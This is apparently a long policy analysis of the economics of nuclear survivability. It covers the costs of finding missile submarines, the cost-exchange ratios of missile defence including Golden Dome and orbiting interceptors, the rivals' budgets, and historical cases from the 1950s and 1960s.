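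Machine learning can recover some of that range by picking out fainter signals. A 3-decibel improvement increases the range by a factor of 1.4 to 2, which cuts the number of sensors needed to between a half and a quarter. This could be very cheap, because one software update can improve every hydrophone already installed. But the programs need recordings of the submarines they are meant to find, and a hunter may have few recordings of the quietest ones. The ocean's own noise also limits how faint a signal the programs can recover. pimpale expects missile submarines to keep their advantage over sonar even after considerable improvement in signal processing.

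Ships can also use active sonar, sending out sound and listening for the echo, which works even against a silent submarine. Pimpale estimates that low-frequency active sonar has a range of about 50 to 100 kilometres, though the exact figures are secret. The table gives the number of ships needed to watch a whole sea at once, ignoring overlap between the areas they cover. It assumes $456 million a ship, because seven new American surveillance ships that tow sonar arrays could cost up to $3.2 billion.

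| Area | Square kilometres | Ships at 100 km range | Ships at 50 km range | Cost of ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barents Sea | 1.4 million | 45 | 180 | $20–80 billion |
| South China Sea | 3.5 million | 110 | 450 | $50–200 billion |
| Open-ocean patrol area (hypothetical) | 40 million | 1,300 | 5,100 | $0.6–2.3 trillion |

Searching the Barents Sea looks affordable for a rich state, but the ships would have to operate in waters that Russia defends, and their sonar would reveal their positions. American submarines patrol without a defending fleet, but China would have to search a much larger area to find them. The hunter could save money by moving its ships around, but its sightings would be older.

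Underwater drones called gliders can stay at sea for months and cost a few hundred thousand dollars or less. At about a kilometre an hour, they are too slow to follow a submarine, but they could form a barrier across a strait. If each glider could hear a boat 5 kilometres away, 30 would cover a gap of 300 kilometres, and 90 would allow for replacements and cost $18 million at $200,000 each. The detection range for a quiet boat might be much shorter, and a glider has to surface to send a radio report.

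Larger drones are faster but more expensive. By 2022, the cost of the US Navy's first five Orcas, underwater drones with a range of about 6,500 nautical miles, had reached roughly $124 million each. A battery-powered drone would still struggle to follow a nuclear submarine, because the power needed to push a hull through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed.

Surface drones could make trailing much cheaper. The American Sea Hunter, an unmanned ship designed to follow submarines with sonar, cost about $20 million. Three would cost $60 million, compared with $15 billion for three attack submarines. If such a ship could reliably follow a missile submarine, the cost ratio for extra missile submarines at sea would strongly favour the disarming side. The retaliating side could respond by blocking, jamming or disabling the drone, or by keeping its submarines in defended waters. These responses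 could be cheap, but some would require attacking another state's ships in peacetime.

The retaliating side can use the same sensors to find the attack submarines that hunt its missile submarines. Britain's planned Atlantic Bastion network would combine drones, ships and aircraft to watch for Russian submarines in the North Atlantic, and could help protect British missile submarines there.

Magnetometers can detect a submarine because its steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Conventional ones work at a few hundred metres. pimpale cites a Chinese superconducting detector from 2017 that could supposedly detect a submarine at 6 kilometres. The signal falls with the cube of the distance, so it is 1,000 times weaker at 6 kilometres than at 600 metres. Superconducting instruments may be sensitive enough to detect it, but they also pick up ocean waves and natural changes in the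 magnetic field, which can hide the signal. The 6-kilometre figure appears to be an estimate of what the instrument could do, so planners would need a test at sea before relying on it.

If the claim is right, a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour could search 2,400 square kilometres an hour, and about 580 drones could search the whole Barents Sea every hour. At $10 million each, they would cost about $6 billion, before replacements and losses. Searching the open-ocean area in the table as often would take about 17,000 drones, which would cost about $170 billion.

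**Satellites.** Radar satellites can't see a submerged submarine, but they might see its wake. The height of the surface waves it makes shrinks with depth by a factor of about

e^(−gd/v²)

where d is the depth, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. At a depth of 100 metres and a speed of 20 knots, the factor is about one ten-thousandth. At 5 knots it is effectively zero. A slow, deep submarine may still disturb layers of water below the surface, but natural currents and waves do the same. Heat is also hard to detect. If the reactor releases 20 megawatts into a wake 10 metres wide and 10 metres deep, it warms the water by only about 0.02 degrees.

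A satellite could instead shine a laser into the sea. In very clear water, less than 1 per cent of the light would survive the trip to a submarine 100 metres down and back, and about one part in 22,000 would survive the round trip to 200 metres. In murky coastal water, about two parts in a billion would survive the round trip to 100 metres. Clouds would also block the laser. pimpale nevertheless considers satellites the most important possibility, because they could search an ocean even if the searcher didn't know roughly where the submarine was. Wakes may be easier to see in shallow home waters, but laser detection is often harder there.

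**Neutrinos.** A submarine's reactor emits about 10¹⁸ neutrinos a second. No shielding can stop them, but almost all of them pass through detectors too. Scaling from a Japanese experiment that detects neutrinos from distant power stations suggests that a 50,000-tonne detector 100 kilometres from a submarine would record roughly one neutrino every three months. pimpale is more hopeful about this method because a recent experiment detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only 3 kilograms, but that target was close to a far more powerful reactor.

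In 2025, several press reports described a Chinese simulation in which a hunt directed by AI left a submarine only about a 5 per cent chance of escaping. The result depends on the designers' assumptions about the sonar, the water and the submarine's tactics. Even if the figure were accurate, independent searches for all eight American boats at sea would have about a 66 per cent chance of finding every one, and a single missed boat could carry around 90 warheads.

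Specialists disagree about which side new technology favours. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones would help the hunters. pimpale reports that a more detailed 2025 study by Stefanick concluded that the submarines' side had more to gain from emerging technologies over the next 20 years. pimpale accepts that this may be right between equals, but thinks a state with a large lead in AI could combine many imperfect sensors and locate enough submarines within two to four years. That estimate assumes that AI also speeds up manufacturing, which pimpale considers the largest uncertainty. Because each sensor has physical limits, a combination of sensors is more plausible than a single breakthrough, but nobody has publicly shown that such a combination can find quiet submarines across an ocean.

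## Missile defence: the cost of stopping the weapons that survive

An attacker that finds seven of a rival's eight submarines still has to deal with the missiles on the eighth. If it can shoot those down, its first strike no longer has to be perfect, which is why pimpale considers missile defence to be what makes a disarming strike workable. Strategists call the disorganised launch of whatever survives a "ragged" retaliation, but it could still be large. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, put the load of a single Russian submarine at 16 missiles and about 100 warheads.

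### How a first strike changes the ratio

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, illustrates the usual problem with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. The ratio is 10, but if a strike first destroys a fraction f of the missiles, each missile the retaliating side adds leaves the interceptors only 1 − f of a missile to stop, on average. The ratio becomes

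10 × (1 − f)

It is 5 if the strike destroys half the missiles, 1 if it destroys 90 per cent and 0.1 if it destroys 99 per cent.

These ratios are too low because the disarming side must also pay for the strike. If a $1 million warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, each added missile costs the disarming side $1 million for the warhead and an average of $1 million for interceptors, which makes the ratio 2. A second warhead would cost another $1 million and save only $0.9 million of interceptors, so the disarming side would use only one. Kent's team balanced Minutemen against interceptors around cities in the same way in 1964.

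The retaliating side also chooses which missiles to add. A strike that could destroy 90 per cent of its existing force might destroy very few of the next ones if it puts them on submarines. In this hypothetical example, stopping a missile still costs $10 million:

| Missile added | Its cost | Chance the strike destroys it | Cost of striking it | Average cost of interceptors | Marginal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
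| In a silo | $1 million | 90% | $1 million | $1 million | 2 |
| On a dispersed mobile launcher | $2 million | 50% | $2 million | $5 million | 3.5 |
| On a submarine at sea | $4 million | 0% | 0 | $10 million | 2.5 |

The submarine missile is a better buy than the silo missile as long as it costs less than five times as much.

### Ground-based interceptors, decoys and extra warheads

A long-range missile burns its engines for three to five minutes, in the boost phase. It then releases its warheads, which coast through space for most of the flight before they re-enter the atmosphere. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California designed to hit warheads while they coast. According to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, even a moderate attack would overwhelm these interceptors.

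pimpale gives each interceptor a 55 per cent chance of success, which is close to the system's record in its intercept tests. If the United States fired four interceptors at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. If it fired two at each, it could engage 22, but four or five would get through on average. Both calculations assume that each interceptor's success is independent of the others. A decoy that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

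The tests were also easier than a real attack would be. Lamb and Grego cite a 2025 American Physical Society review, which Lamb chaired, that found no American system has been shown to be able to intercept even one missile or warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack. It also concluded that over the next 15 years, even with planned improvements, the ground-based system would not reliably stop more than a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

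More interceptors would be expensive, but a first strike could make them worth buying. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) includes two new ground-based sites in its estimate for a larger defence. Each would have 60 interceptors, a radar and a command facility, and would cost about $15 billion, according to a summary by the website New Space Economy. If the United States fired two interceptors at each target, a site could engage 30 targets at $500 million each. Suppose a single-warhead missile and its silo cost $100 million. The ratio of defensive to offensive cost is then 5. If a first strike destroys 90 per cent of the missiles, the ratio falls to 0.5, excluding the cost of the strike, and the disarming side would spend less than the side building silos.

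Decoys could reverse that result cheaply. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a balloon shaped like a warhead follows the same path as a real one. If every missile released one decoy that radar could not distinguish from a warhead, the number of targets would double and the ratio after the strike would rise from 0.5 to 1. Nine such decoys per missile would raise it to 5. Air slows light decoys during re-entry, but by then the warhead is about a minute from the ground, and only interceptors near its target can reach it.

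A state can also put more real warheads on its existing missiles, as Russia and the United States have been free to do since New START expired. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that each could roughly double its deployed strategic warheads by fully loading its missiles and bombers. If mounting a stored warhead costs $5 million and stopping it costs $500 million, the ratio is 100. Even if a strike destroys 90 per cent of the missiles, the ratio is still 10.

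Loading extra warheads takes time, because crews have to open each silo or bring each submarine into port, and the added weight shortens a missile's range. Extra warheads also make a missile in a silo a more valuable target, as they did for the MX. They therefore add most to retaliation when they are on submarines at sea during the attack.

### Interceptors in orbit

An interceptor that hits a missile in the boost phase can stop all its warheads and decoys at once. It has to be within a few hundred kilometres when the missile is launched, so interceptors meant for missiles deep inside Russia or China have to be based in orbit. A satellite in low orbit cannot stay above one place, so at any moment most of the interceptors are over oceans or other countries, a problem known as absenteeism.

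Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculated how many interceptors the United States would need against particular missile fields. The interceptors available are those that can reach the field before the missiles' engines stop. Their results fit the formula

N = m × 4R² sin L / (vt + r)²

where m is the number of missiles launched together, R the Earth's radius, L the northernmost latitude the system must cover, v the interceptor's speed and r the radius of the missile field. The time available, t, is the missile's burn time minus the time needed to detect the launch and release the interceptor.

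The missiles meant for China's 110 silos at Hami probably burn for about 190 seconds. If the United States took 30 seconds to respond, a space-based interceptor travelling at 4 kilometres a second would have 160 seconds to reach a missile, enough to cover 640 kilometres. Only about one interceptor in 248 would be within that range, so the United States would need about 27,300 interceptors to have one in range for each missile. Starlink, the largest existing constellation, has roughly 10,500 satellites.

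| Target | Missiles launched together | Time before interception is too late | Interceptors in orbit for each one in range | Interceptors needed | Initial cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean mobile missiles (hypothetical fast-burning type) | 4 | 100 seconds | 1,412 | 5,646 | $24 billion |
| Chinese silo missiles at Hami | 110 | 190 seconds | 248 | 27,319 | $118 billion |
| Russian Sarmat heavy missiles | 34 | 345 seconds | 78 | 2,646 | $11 billion |

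The constellation for intercepting Sarmat missiles looks cheap because the calculation allows interception up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time most of the warheads would have left the missile. Lair and colleagues write that a version with two interceptors per missile would cost about $4 billion, but their table implies about $23 billion.

These figures include only one interceptor per missile, with no spares for misses. The satellites would also fall out of orbit after about five years, so the United States would have to replace about a fifth of them every year.

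### Cheap replies to interceptors in orbit

The number of interceptors needed is roughly proportional to 1/t², so the best countermeasure is a missile that burns faster. Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if it were about 5 per cent heavier. If China's missiles at Hami burned this fast, the formula gives about 130,000 interceptors instead of 27,300. At the price Lair and colleagues assume, the extra interceptors would cost about $440 billion. Even if China had to replace all 110 missiles at $100 million each, it would spend $11 billion, so the defender would spend about 40 times as much as China.

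The number of interceptors needed rises in proportion to the number of missiles launched at once. Each missile added at Hami would require another 248 interceptors, costing about $1.1 billion. Some of the missiles could be cheap and unarmed, since an automated defence would have only seconds to tell them apart from armed ones. China could also launch its silo missiles first to draw the interceptors, then fire mobile missiles through the resulting gap in the defence.

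A missile with several warheads normally carries them on one vehicle, called a bus, which releases them one at a time. A state could instead give each warhead its own small engine, so that the warheads separate as soon as the main engines stop. An interceptor arriving just afterward would hit only one. Russia tested this arrangement in 2017. The engines add weight, so the missile might carry fewer warheads.

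The retaliating side could also attack the satellites. A 1990 study at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cited by Lair and colleagues, estimated a cost ratio of about 40 to 1 in favour of small ground-launched weapons against undefended interceptor satellites. The anti-satellite missiles that China and Russia have tested probably cost much more than the weapons in the study.

A first strike would weaken some of these replies more than others. A fast-burning engine or a set of decoys would still work on a single surviving missile. Large salvos and attacks on satellites require many launchers to act together, and the strike would target the command systems that coordinate them. If the surviving launchers fired one at a time, the defence would need far fewer interceptors than against a salvo.

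Destroying 90 per cent of the missiles at Hami would reduce the number of interceptors needed from 27,300 to about 2,700. But if a surviving submarine at the same latitude fired 16 missiles of similar burn time at nearly the same moment, stopping them would require about 4,300.

### What Golden Dome would cost

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the United States against missile attack by any adversary, including Russia and China. The programme became known as Golden Dome. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, put its cost at $185 billion over ten years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he announced in September that the first stage, due by 2028, would concentrate on defending against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by states such as North Korea. A second stage, due by 2035,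 would use newer technology.

| Estimate | Period | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, March 2026 | 10 years | $185 billion |
| CBO, May 2026 | 20 years | $1.2 trillion |
| CBO, without interceptors in orbit | 20 years | $448 billion |
| Todd Harrison, American Enterprise Institute | not given | $250 billion to $2.4 trillion |

Harrison's range comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what they include. The Pentagon has not published its design and refused to brief CBO on it, so CBO priced its own system that would meet the president's order. Guetlein says his programme is building something different.

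CBO's system would have 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough to fire two at each of ten missiles launched at about the same time. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports CBO's estimates that the satellites would cost an average of $22 million each and that the United States would have to build about 30,000 of them over 20 years. This part of the system would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once.

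Some of that money would pay for development, so the marginal cost is lower. New Space Economy reports that five times as many interceptors would cost about $3 trillion. The extra $2.3 trillion would engage 40 more missiles, at about $56 billion each. If the retaliating side paid $100 million for each missile, the ratio would be about 560, and a first strike would have to destroy more than 99.8 per cent of the added missiles to bring the ratio below 1. The missiles' running costs would change the result very little.

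Guetlein has not committed the Pentagon to putting interceptors in orbit. He told Congress in April that the Pentagon would not produce them unless they were "affordable and scalable" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Twelve companies are competing to develop them, and all passed a first round of ground tests in August. Flight tests begin in 2027. Funding is also uncertain, because Trump's request for another $18 billion for Golden Dome in the 2027 budget is now unlikely to pass.

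### The case for building defences anyway

Supporters argue that space has become much cheaper since the 1980s, but how much this helps depends on the price of the interceptor. Lair and colleagues calculate that launching a 715-kilogram satellite costs about $3 million at current prices and the interceptor inside it only $1.3 million, so cheaper launch would more than halve the total. They call $1.3 million the extreme low end. The kill vehicle on an existing ground-based interceptor cost about $60 million in today's money. CBO already assumed a very low launch price of $500 a kilogram, at which launch accounts for less than 5 per cent of the cost.

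This table shows the cost of engaging one more missile at Hami with two interceptors, which requires about 497 satellites. Each row applies a different price estimate to the same constellation, although the estimates are for different designs. The missile and its silo are assumed to cost China $100 million.

| Price per satellite, including launch | Cost of one more missile to the United States | Ratio with no first strike | Ratio if a strike destroys 90% |
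|---|---|---|---|
| $1.7 million (lowest interceptor price, $500/kg launch) | $0.8 billion | 8 | 0.8 |
| $4.3 million (lowest interceptor price, current launch prices) | $2.1 billion | 21 | 2.1 |
| $12.5 million (a 2025 proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton) | $6.2 billion | 62 | 6.2 |
| $22 million (CBO) | $10.9 billion | 109 | 10.9 |

The disarming side gets a ratio below 1 only if interceptors cost the lowest price, its first strike succeeds and the silos hold no faster-burning missiles. That ratio, 0.8, excludes the cost of the strike and covers only the first five years. Over 20 years the United States would have to buy the constellation about four times, which would raise the ratio to about 3. A state that intended to strike within five years would buy it only once. Pimpale expects AI to make interceptors far cheaper than any of these prices.

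Costlow argues that a defence can be worth having even at a bad cost-exchange ratio. The United States buys aircraft carriers for $13 billion each, although an enemy could sink one with much cheaper weapons. In his example of a defence that could stop 200 missiles, a rival planning a limited attack would have to fire more than 200. Washington might take that for the start of an all-out first strike, so the rival might not fire at all. And if interceptors stopped ten North Korean warheads on their way to American cities, nobody would complain that they cost more than the warheads.

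These are good reasons to value a defence against a small or cautious attacker. But a larger rival might still build more missiles in response, which was the problem Nitze's test was meant to detect. The 200-missile example also depends on the rival wanting to limit the war, but a state that had just lost most of its nuclear force would have little reason to hold back the rest.

A partial defence could still help a country attempting a disarming strike. CBO's system could engage ten missiles at once, about 3 per cent of the 320 that China's three new silo fields could hold. With it, a strike on the silos would have to destroy about 97 per cent of the missiles instead of all of them, if the interceptors worked and the surviving missiles carried nothing to defeat them. CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with their current forces, but that applies to forces the United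 States has not already attacked.

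## When a richer state can afford a bad ratio

A disarming side with a much larger budget than its rival's may be able to live with an unfavourable cost-exchange ratio. It can outspend its rival when

disarming side's budget / retaliating side's budget > cost-exchange ratio

Suppose the ratio is 3 and the retaliating side spends its whole budget of 10 units on survivability. The disarming side needs 30 units to cancel that. If its budget is ten times its rival's, it has 70 units left over. If its budget is only twice its rival's, it has 20 units, which cancel 6.7 of the rival's 10. The rival keeps the benefit of the other 3.3 and gains another 3.3 each year that both sides repeat the spending.

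The budgets in the rule are what each side will spend on this contest, which may be a small part of its wealth. At a ratio of 3, a state with ten times its rival's wealth can keep up by spending a share of its wealth 0.3 times as large as its rival's. With only twice the wealth, it must spend a share 1.5 times as large. That is hard for a state with many other commitments, especially if the rival regards its own nuclear force as the one thing it must not lose.

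Fixed costs increase the budget needed to disarm a rival. If the disarming side in the example must first spend 80 units on surveillance satellites, it needs 110 units in all, so a budget of 100 is not enough. A state that cannot yet disarm its rival therefore has to use the total ratio in the rule.

### Why making a rival spend is not a gain in itself

The disarming side might count each dollar it forces its rival to spend as a benefit. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1967) set out to defend this way of thinking against a colleague, Frederic Scherer, and found it harder to defend than he had expected.

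The reasoning works in a zero-sum contest, where one side's loss is exactly the other's gain. If a rival buys more shelters and has less money for tanks, the disarming side gains because the rival has fewer tanks, and the dollar figure is only a convenient measure of the missing tanks. If the rival's government instead takes the money from civilians, its army stays as strong as before and the disarming side gains nothing. Schelling added that there is no reason to expect market exchange rates or shares of national income to give the right conversion between the two budgets.

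Nuclear rivalry is not zero-sum, because both sides would lose from a war. Each may also prefer the other to own some kinds of weapon rather than others. In Schelling's example, a rival wants 50 missiles to survive an attack, and buys 100 "semihardened" missiles at $1 each, of which half would survive. The other state then invents a device that would destroy three-quarters of them. The rival has three ways to get back to 50 survivors:

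| Rival's force | Total cost | Missiles that survive an attack | Missiles available for a first strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semihardened, before the device | $100 | 50 | 100 |
| 200 semihardened | $200 | 50 | 200 |
| 50 fully hardened, at $2.20 each | $110 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 soft, at $0.55 each | $110 | 50 | 200 |

Hardened missiles and soft ones both cost the rival an extra $10. The hardened force halves the number of missiles the rival could fire in a first strike, and the soft force doubles it. The rival chooses the soft force if soft missiles cost $0.53 each, but the hardened force if they cost $0.57. A state that mainly feared attack would welcome the hardened force and be alarmed by the soft one, although the cost it had imposed was nearly the same. A state that wanted to disarm its rival would gain little from either, because 50 missiles would still survive.

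A state gains by making a rival spend on countermeasures when the rival's budget is more or less fixed and the money comes out of forces that threaten the first state. Schelling cited the economist Burton Klein's finding that air defence took up to a third of German military production at the height of the Allied bombing. The countermeasure must also be cheap enough for the rival to buy, because otherwise the threat diverts no money.

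A state can also gain without making its rival spend an extra dollar. Schelling considered a rival with a fixed budget to divide between missiles and the sites that hold them. If it buys X missiles and Y sites, and faces M attacking missiles, each of which a site has a chance P of surviving, the expected number of surviving missiles is

X × P^(M/Y)

Suppose the rival can buy 100 missiles, 100 sites, or any mixture, and faces 100 attacking missiles, each with an even chance of destroying a site. Its best choice is about 44 missiles spread over 56 sites, and 13 missiles survive. If the price of a site doubles, the rival's best choice is about 33 missiles on 34 sites, and only four survive, though it spends the same amount. Schelling warned that a minor change to the model could reverse part of the result, so that more expensive sites led the rival to buy more missiles. He concluded that neither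 the size nor even the sign of the enemy's costs is a reliable guide to one's own gain.

### Should the ratio decide what to buy?

Schelling was asked whether he would buy a $100 nylon vest to protect himself from a five-cent bullet. The vest costs 2,000 times as much as the bullet, but anyone who wants to live would buy it. He thought the question was backwards, and that the person buying the bullet needed to look at the prices.

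Costlow makes a similar argument for missile defences that fail Nitze's test. He thinks people who use the test seldom state its four assumptions: that the adversary knows the true ratio and is confident of it, that it wants to spend the money needed to defeat the defence, that it can spend that money when it may have more pressing needs, and that it does not already believe its missiles can get through. He points out that senior Russian officials have repeatedly said theirs can.

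Costlow also objects that critics apply the test only to missile defence, although tanks and F-35 fighters would fail it too. He would start instead with the objective and what it is worth. He borrows an example from the economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, in which Allied planners in the Second World War looked for the cheapest way to sink enemy ships. Their aim was to stop the ships from doing their job, and laying mines might have done that at lower cost while sinking fewer ships. He would likewise judge a defence by whether it deters an attack or limits the damage, and would accept a high price because defending the country matters so much.

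This is a good argument about how much a state should be willing to pay, but it does not show that the state can keep what it has bought once a rival responds, which is the problem Nitze's test addressed. Suppose each five-cent bullet ruined a $100 vest. An enemy with $5 could then ruin $10,000 worth of vests, however much the wearer valued his life.

Costlow's assumptions are best read as reasons why a rival might not respond. A rival can misjudge the ratio, run out of money or have other priorities, and a lucky state may keep a lead it would have lost if the rival had responded. China's silo fields suggest that it would be unwise to count on such luck if, as Zhang argues, China built them mainly out of fear of American counterforce. Russia's confidence that its missiles can get through is also weak support for building defences. If Russia is right, it has no need to respond because the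 defences have not yet weakened its deterrent. Whether an adversary can afford to respond depends on its budget, and there is some evidence on that.

### What the budgets allow

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates total military spending for 2025 but gives no figure for North Korea. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates nuclear spending in *Premeditated* (ICAN 2026), which also puts North Korea's total military spending at about $11 billion. The last column of the table shows the highest ratio the richer side could afford if it spent a tenth of its military budget on the contest and the poorer side spent all its nuclear money on survivability.

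| Richer side / poorer side | Military spending ($ billion) | Budget ratio | Nuclear spending ($ billion) | Budget ratio | Highest affordable cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States / North Korea | 954 / 11 | 87 | 69.2 / 0.66 | 105 | 145 |
| India / Pakistan | 92.1 / 11.9 | 7.7 | 2.8 / 1.5 | 1.9 | 6 |
| United States / Russia | 954 / 190 | 5.0 | 69.2 / 9.5 | 7.3 | 10 |
| United States / China | 954 / 336 | 2.8 | 69.2 / 13.5 | 5.1 | 7 |
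| United States / China and Russia | 954 / 526 | 1.8 | 69.2 / 23.0 | 3.0 | 4 |

A tenth of the American military budget is $95 billion a year, more than the country spends on all its nuclear weapons, so the last column describes a very large effort. Nuclear spending is a poor measure of either side's contribution. ICAN's American figure covers forces meant for retaliation, such as the Columbia-class submarines, which received $9.9 billion in 2025. The Virginia-class attack submarines, which could trail an enemy's missile boats, received $13.9 billion, but they carry conventional weapons and probably fall outside ICAN's count.

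Against China, the United States could afford to match extra silos at any of the marginal ratios, from 1 to 3, that Kent's team calculated in 1964. It could barely afford a ratio of 5, the estimate for trailing submarines that China kept at sea with second crews. It could not afford the ratio of 13 derived from Dombey's figures for doubling the area in which mobile launchers disperse, or the ratio of 560 for CBO's orbiting interceptors. These ratios all come from other decades or other opponents, so they are only a rough guide to what China could impose.

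The comparison with China also overstates the US spending advantage. ICAN has no reliable figure for Chinese nuclear spending, so it assumes 4 per cent of the military budget, a share based on estimates from 2011 and 2020. China has built its three silo fields since then, and the true share may well be higher. SIPRI converts Chinese spending at market exchange rates, the kind of conversion Schelling warned about. Labour and concrete cost less in China, so a dollar probably buys more there.

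China could also spend more. Its military budget was 1.7 per cent of its national income in 2025, against 3.1 per cent for the United States. At the American share, China would have spent about $613 billion, and the United States would have outspent it by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.8. The factor was 3.2 in 2024, according to SIPRI, so it is already falling. The United States also cannot direct all its military spending at China, because money spent on finding Chinese missile trucks in the desert does little against Russian submarines.

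Russia has less room to respond. Its military spending reached 7.5 per cent of national income and 20 per cent of government spending in 2025, the highest government share SIPRI has recorded for Russia, and much of that money is going to the war in Ukraine. But Russia has already paid for a force of thousands of warheads. The United States cannot now disarm that force, so it would have to pay the full cost of gaining that ability before the marginal ratio mattered.

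Whether India can afford a bad ratio against Pakistan depends on which budget it uses. Offsetting all of Pakistan's nuclear spending at a ratio of 3 would cost $4.5 billion a year, well above India's whole nuclear budget but only 5 per cent of its military budget. At a ratio of 13 it would cost about $20 billion, or 21 per cent of the military budget. India also has to prepare for war with China, whose military spending is 3.6 times its own. SIPRI attributes much of Pakistan's 11 per cent increase in military spending in 2025 to new orders for Chinese aircraft and missiles. If China supplied them on easy terms, India would in effect be competing with part of China's budget as well.

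### Small forces facing rich rivals

North Korea is the case in which the rule most favours the disarming side. Lair and colleagues' figures for fast-burning North Korean missiles imply that the United States would need about $6 billion of interceptors in orbit for each missile in a simultaneous launch. If a missile costs $100 million, North Korea's whole nuclear budget would buy six or seven a year, and the United States would pay about $39 billion to offset them, roughly 4 per cent of its military spending. The United States could afford that, even at a cost ratio of 60 to 1. But if North Korea could build the missiles for $20 million each, it could buy 33 a year, and the United States would have to pay nearly $200 billion to offset them. These sums assume that only one interceptor is fired at each missile and use the lowest prices anyone has suggested.

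The rule also assumes that the disarming side can buy what it needs. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), replying to an article by Lieber and Press, argued that the United States could not eliminate North Korea's arsenal because most of its missiles were mobile and a well-prepared enemy could hide them. A barrage would not require knowing where the missiles were, but using Li's figure for the reach of a 100-kiloton warhead, covering all of North Korea would take about 4,600 warheads, more than the American stockpile. Launchers cannot use most of that mountainous country, so an actual barrage would need far fewer, but it would still devastate the peninsula.

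A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of North Korea's warheads would still leave about three of the 60 that ICAN counts, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama (2026).

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that countries with "considerable resources" can keep their forces survivable, though at considerable cost, while those facing rich and technically advanced adversaries will find it increasingly difficult. In their *International Security* policy brief, they expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen.

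Lieber and Press do not put prices on this, but the fixed costs of survivability support their argument. Britain is paying about $41 billion for a fleet that keeps one submarine hidden, equal to 62 years of North Korea's nuclear spending or 27 years of Pakistan's. A poor state is likely to depend on one or two cheap methods, chiefly hiding launchers. Lieber and Press call concealment "fail deadly" because an adversary that learns how to find the weapons could make the whole force vulnerable almost overnight, perhaps without its owner knowing. States usually protect against that by owning several kinds of force, each with its own fixed costs.

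Poor states can respond cheaply by keeping their weapons ready to fire at shorter notice. A South Asian Voices review of Lieber and Press's article argues that improving counterforce pushes an opponent towards higher alert, and so towards launching on a false warning. The reviewer sees India acquiring counterforce capabilities such as more accurate missiles, radar satellites and anti-submarine forces, while Pakistan worries that its arsenal might not survive. Putting missiles on alert would cost Pakistan very little, so it barely affects a cost-exchange ratio, though India would bear much of the added risk.

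## How the race between finding and hiding has gone since 1945

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that a consensus among strategists is exaggerated. Many of them hold that any serious nuclear state can secure its second strike, because weapons are easier to hide than to find. Five episodes since 1945 test this view. In each, a rival could destroy much of a state's nuclear force, or seemed about to gain that ability, and the state either found an answer or lived with the danger. The starting dates are approximate, because most threats became visible gradually.

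### American bombers in the 1950s

In 1956 the United States relied on bombers, including nearly 1,500 medium B-47s and about 270 heavy B-36s. Albert Wohlstetter's team at RAND had been studying since 1953 how much of this force could survive a surprise attack. Wohlstetter (1974) recalled in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* that the bombers were slow to respond and stood at a few soft bases with poor warning and weak air defences.

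The Air Force first protected its bombers by having them take off on warning. Crews could take off on an uncertain alarm without committing the country to war, so commanders could order this repeatedly. This worked against Soviet bombers flying at about 500 miles an hour, but a long-range missile travels at about 13,000, which leaves much less time for warning. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Wohlstetter warned in his essay for RAND that deterrence would be much harder to achieve in the 1960s than most people believed.

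The lasting answer to the threat of a disarming strike was to put missiles in submarines and silos. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1960. The Air Force began the Minuteman programme in 1958 and declared the missile operational in December 1962 (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, *The U.S. ICBM Force*, 1975). These deployments came seven to nine years after RAND's first basing study, but only three to five after Sputnik. The Soviet Union still had few intercontinental missiles in 1961, so most of the American response came before most of the Soviet missiles it was meant to survive.

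The United States probably spent more on these missiles than the Soviet Union had spent on the forces that prompted them. The Minuteman programme, including later versions, cost about $19 billion, excluding construction and running costs. But the missiles replaced forces that were even more expensive. Wohlstetter calculated that the annual American strategic budget fell from more than $19 billion in its peak years between 1956 and 1961 to $6.8 billion in 1974, in 1974 dollars. Part of that fall came from scrapping air defences, so the missiles alone saved less than the full difference.

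### The Soviet force of the early 1960s

Soviet bombers were in a worse position. American intelligence was finding their bases in the 1950s, though most RAND analysts assumed it could not do so in such a large and secretive country. In a project called Wringer, interrogators questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists. U-2 spy planes followed, and from 1960 Corona satellites could photograph the whole country. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew the intelligence, called Soviet bombers "sitting ducks". He wrote in 1960 that they had no ground alert and took six to eight hours to load.

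Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, quotes Henry Kissinger's estimate that during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis the Soviet Union had 60 to 70 truly strategic weapons and the United States about 2,000. Even so, destroying all the Soviet weapons would have been difficult. If an attack had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 65 weapons, independently of the others, it would have had about a 4 per cent chance of destroying them all. With a 99 per cent chance for each weapon, that would have risen to only 52 per cent.

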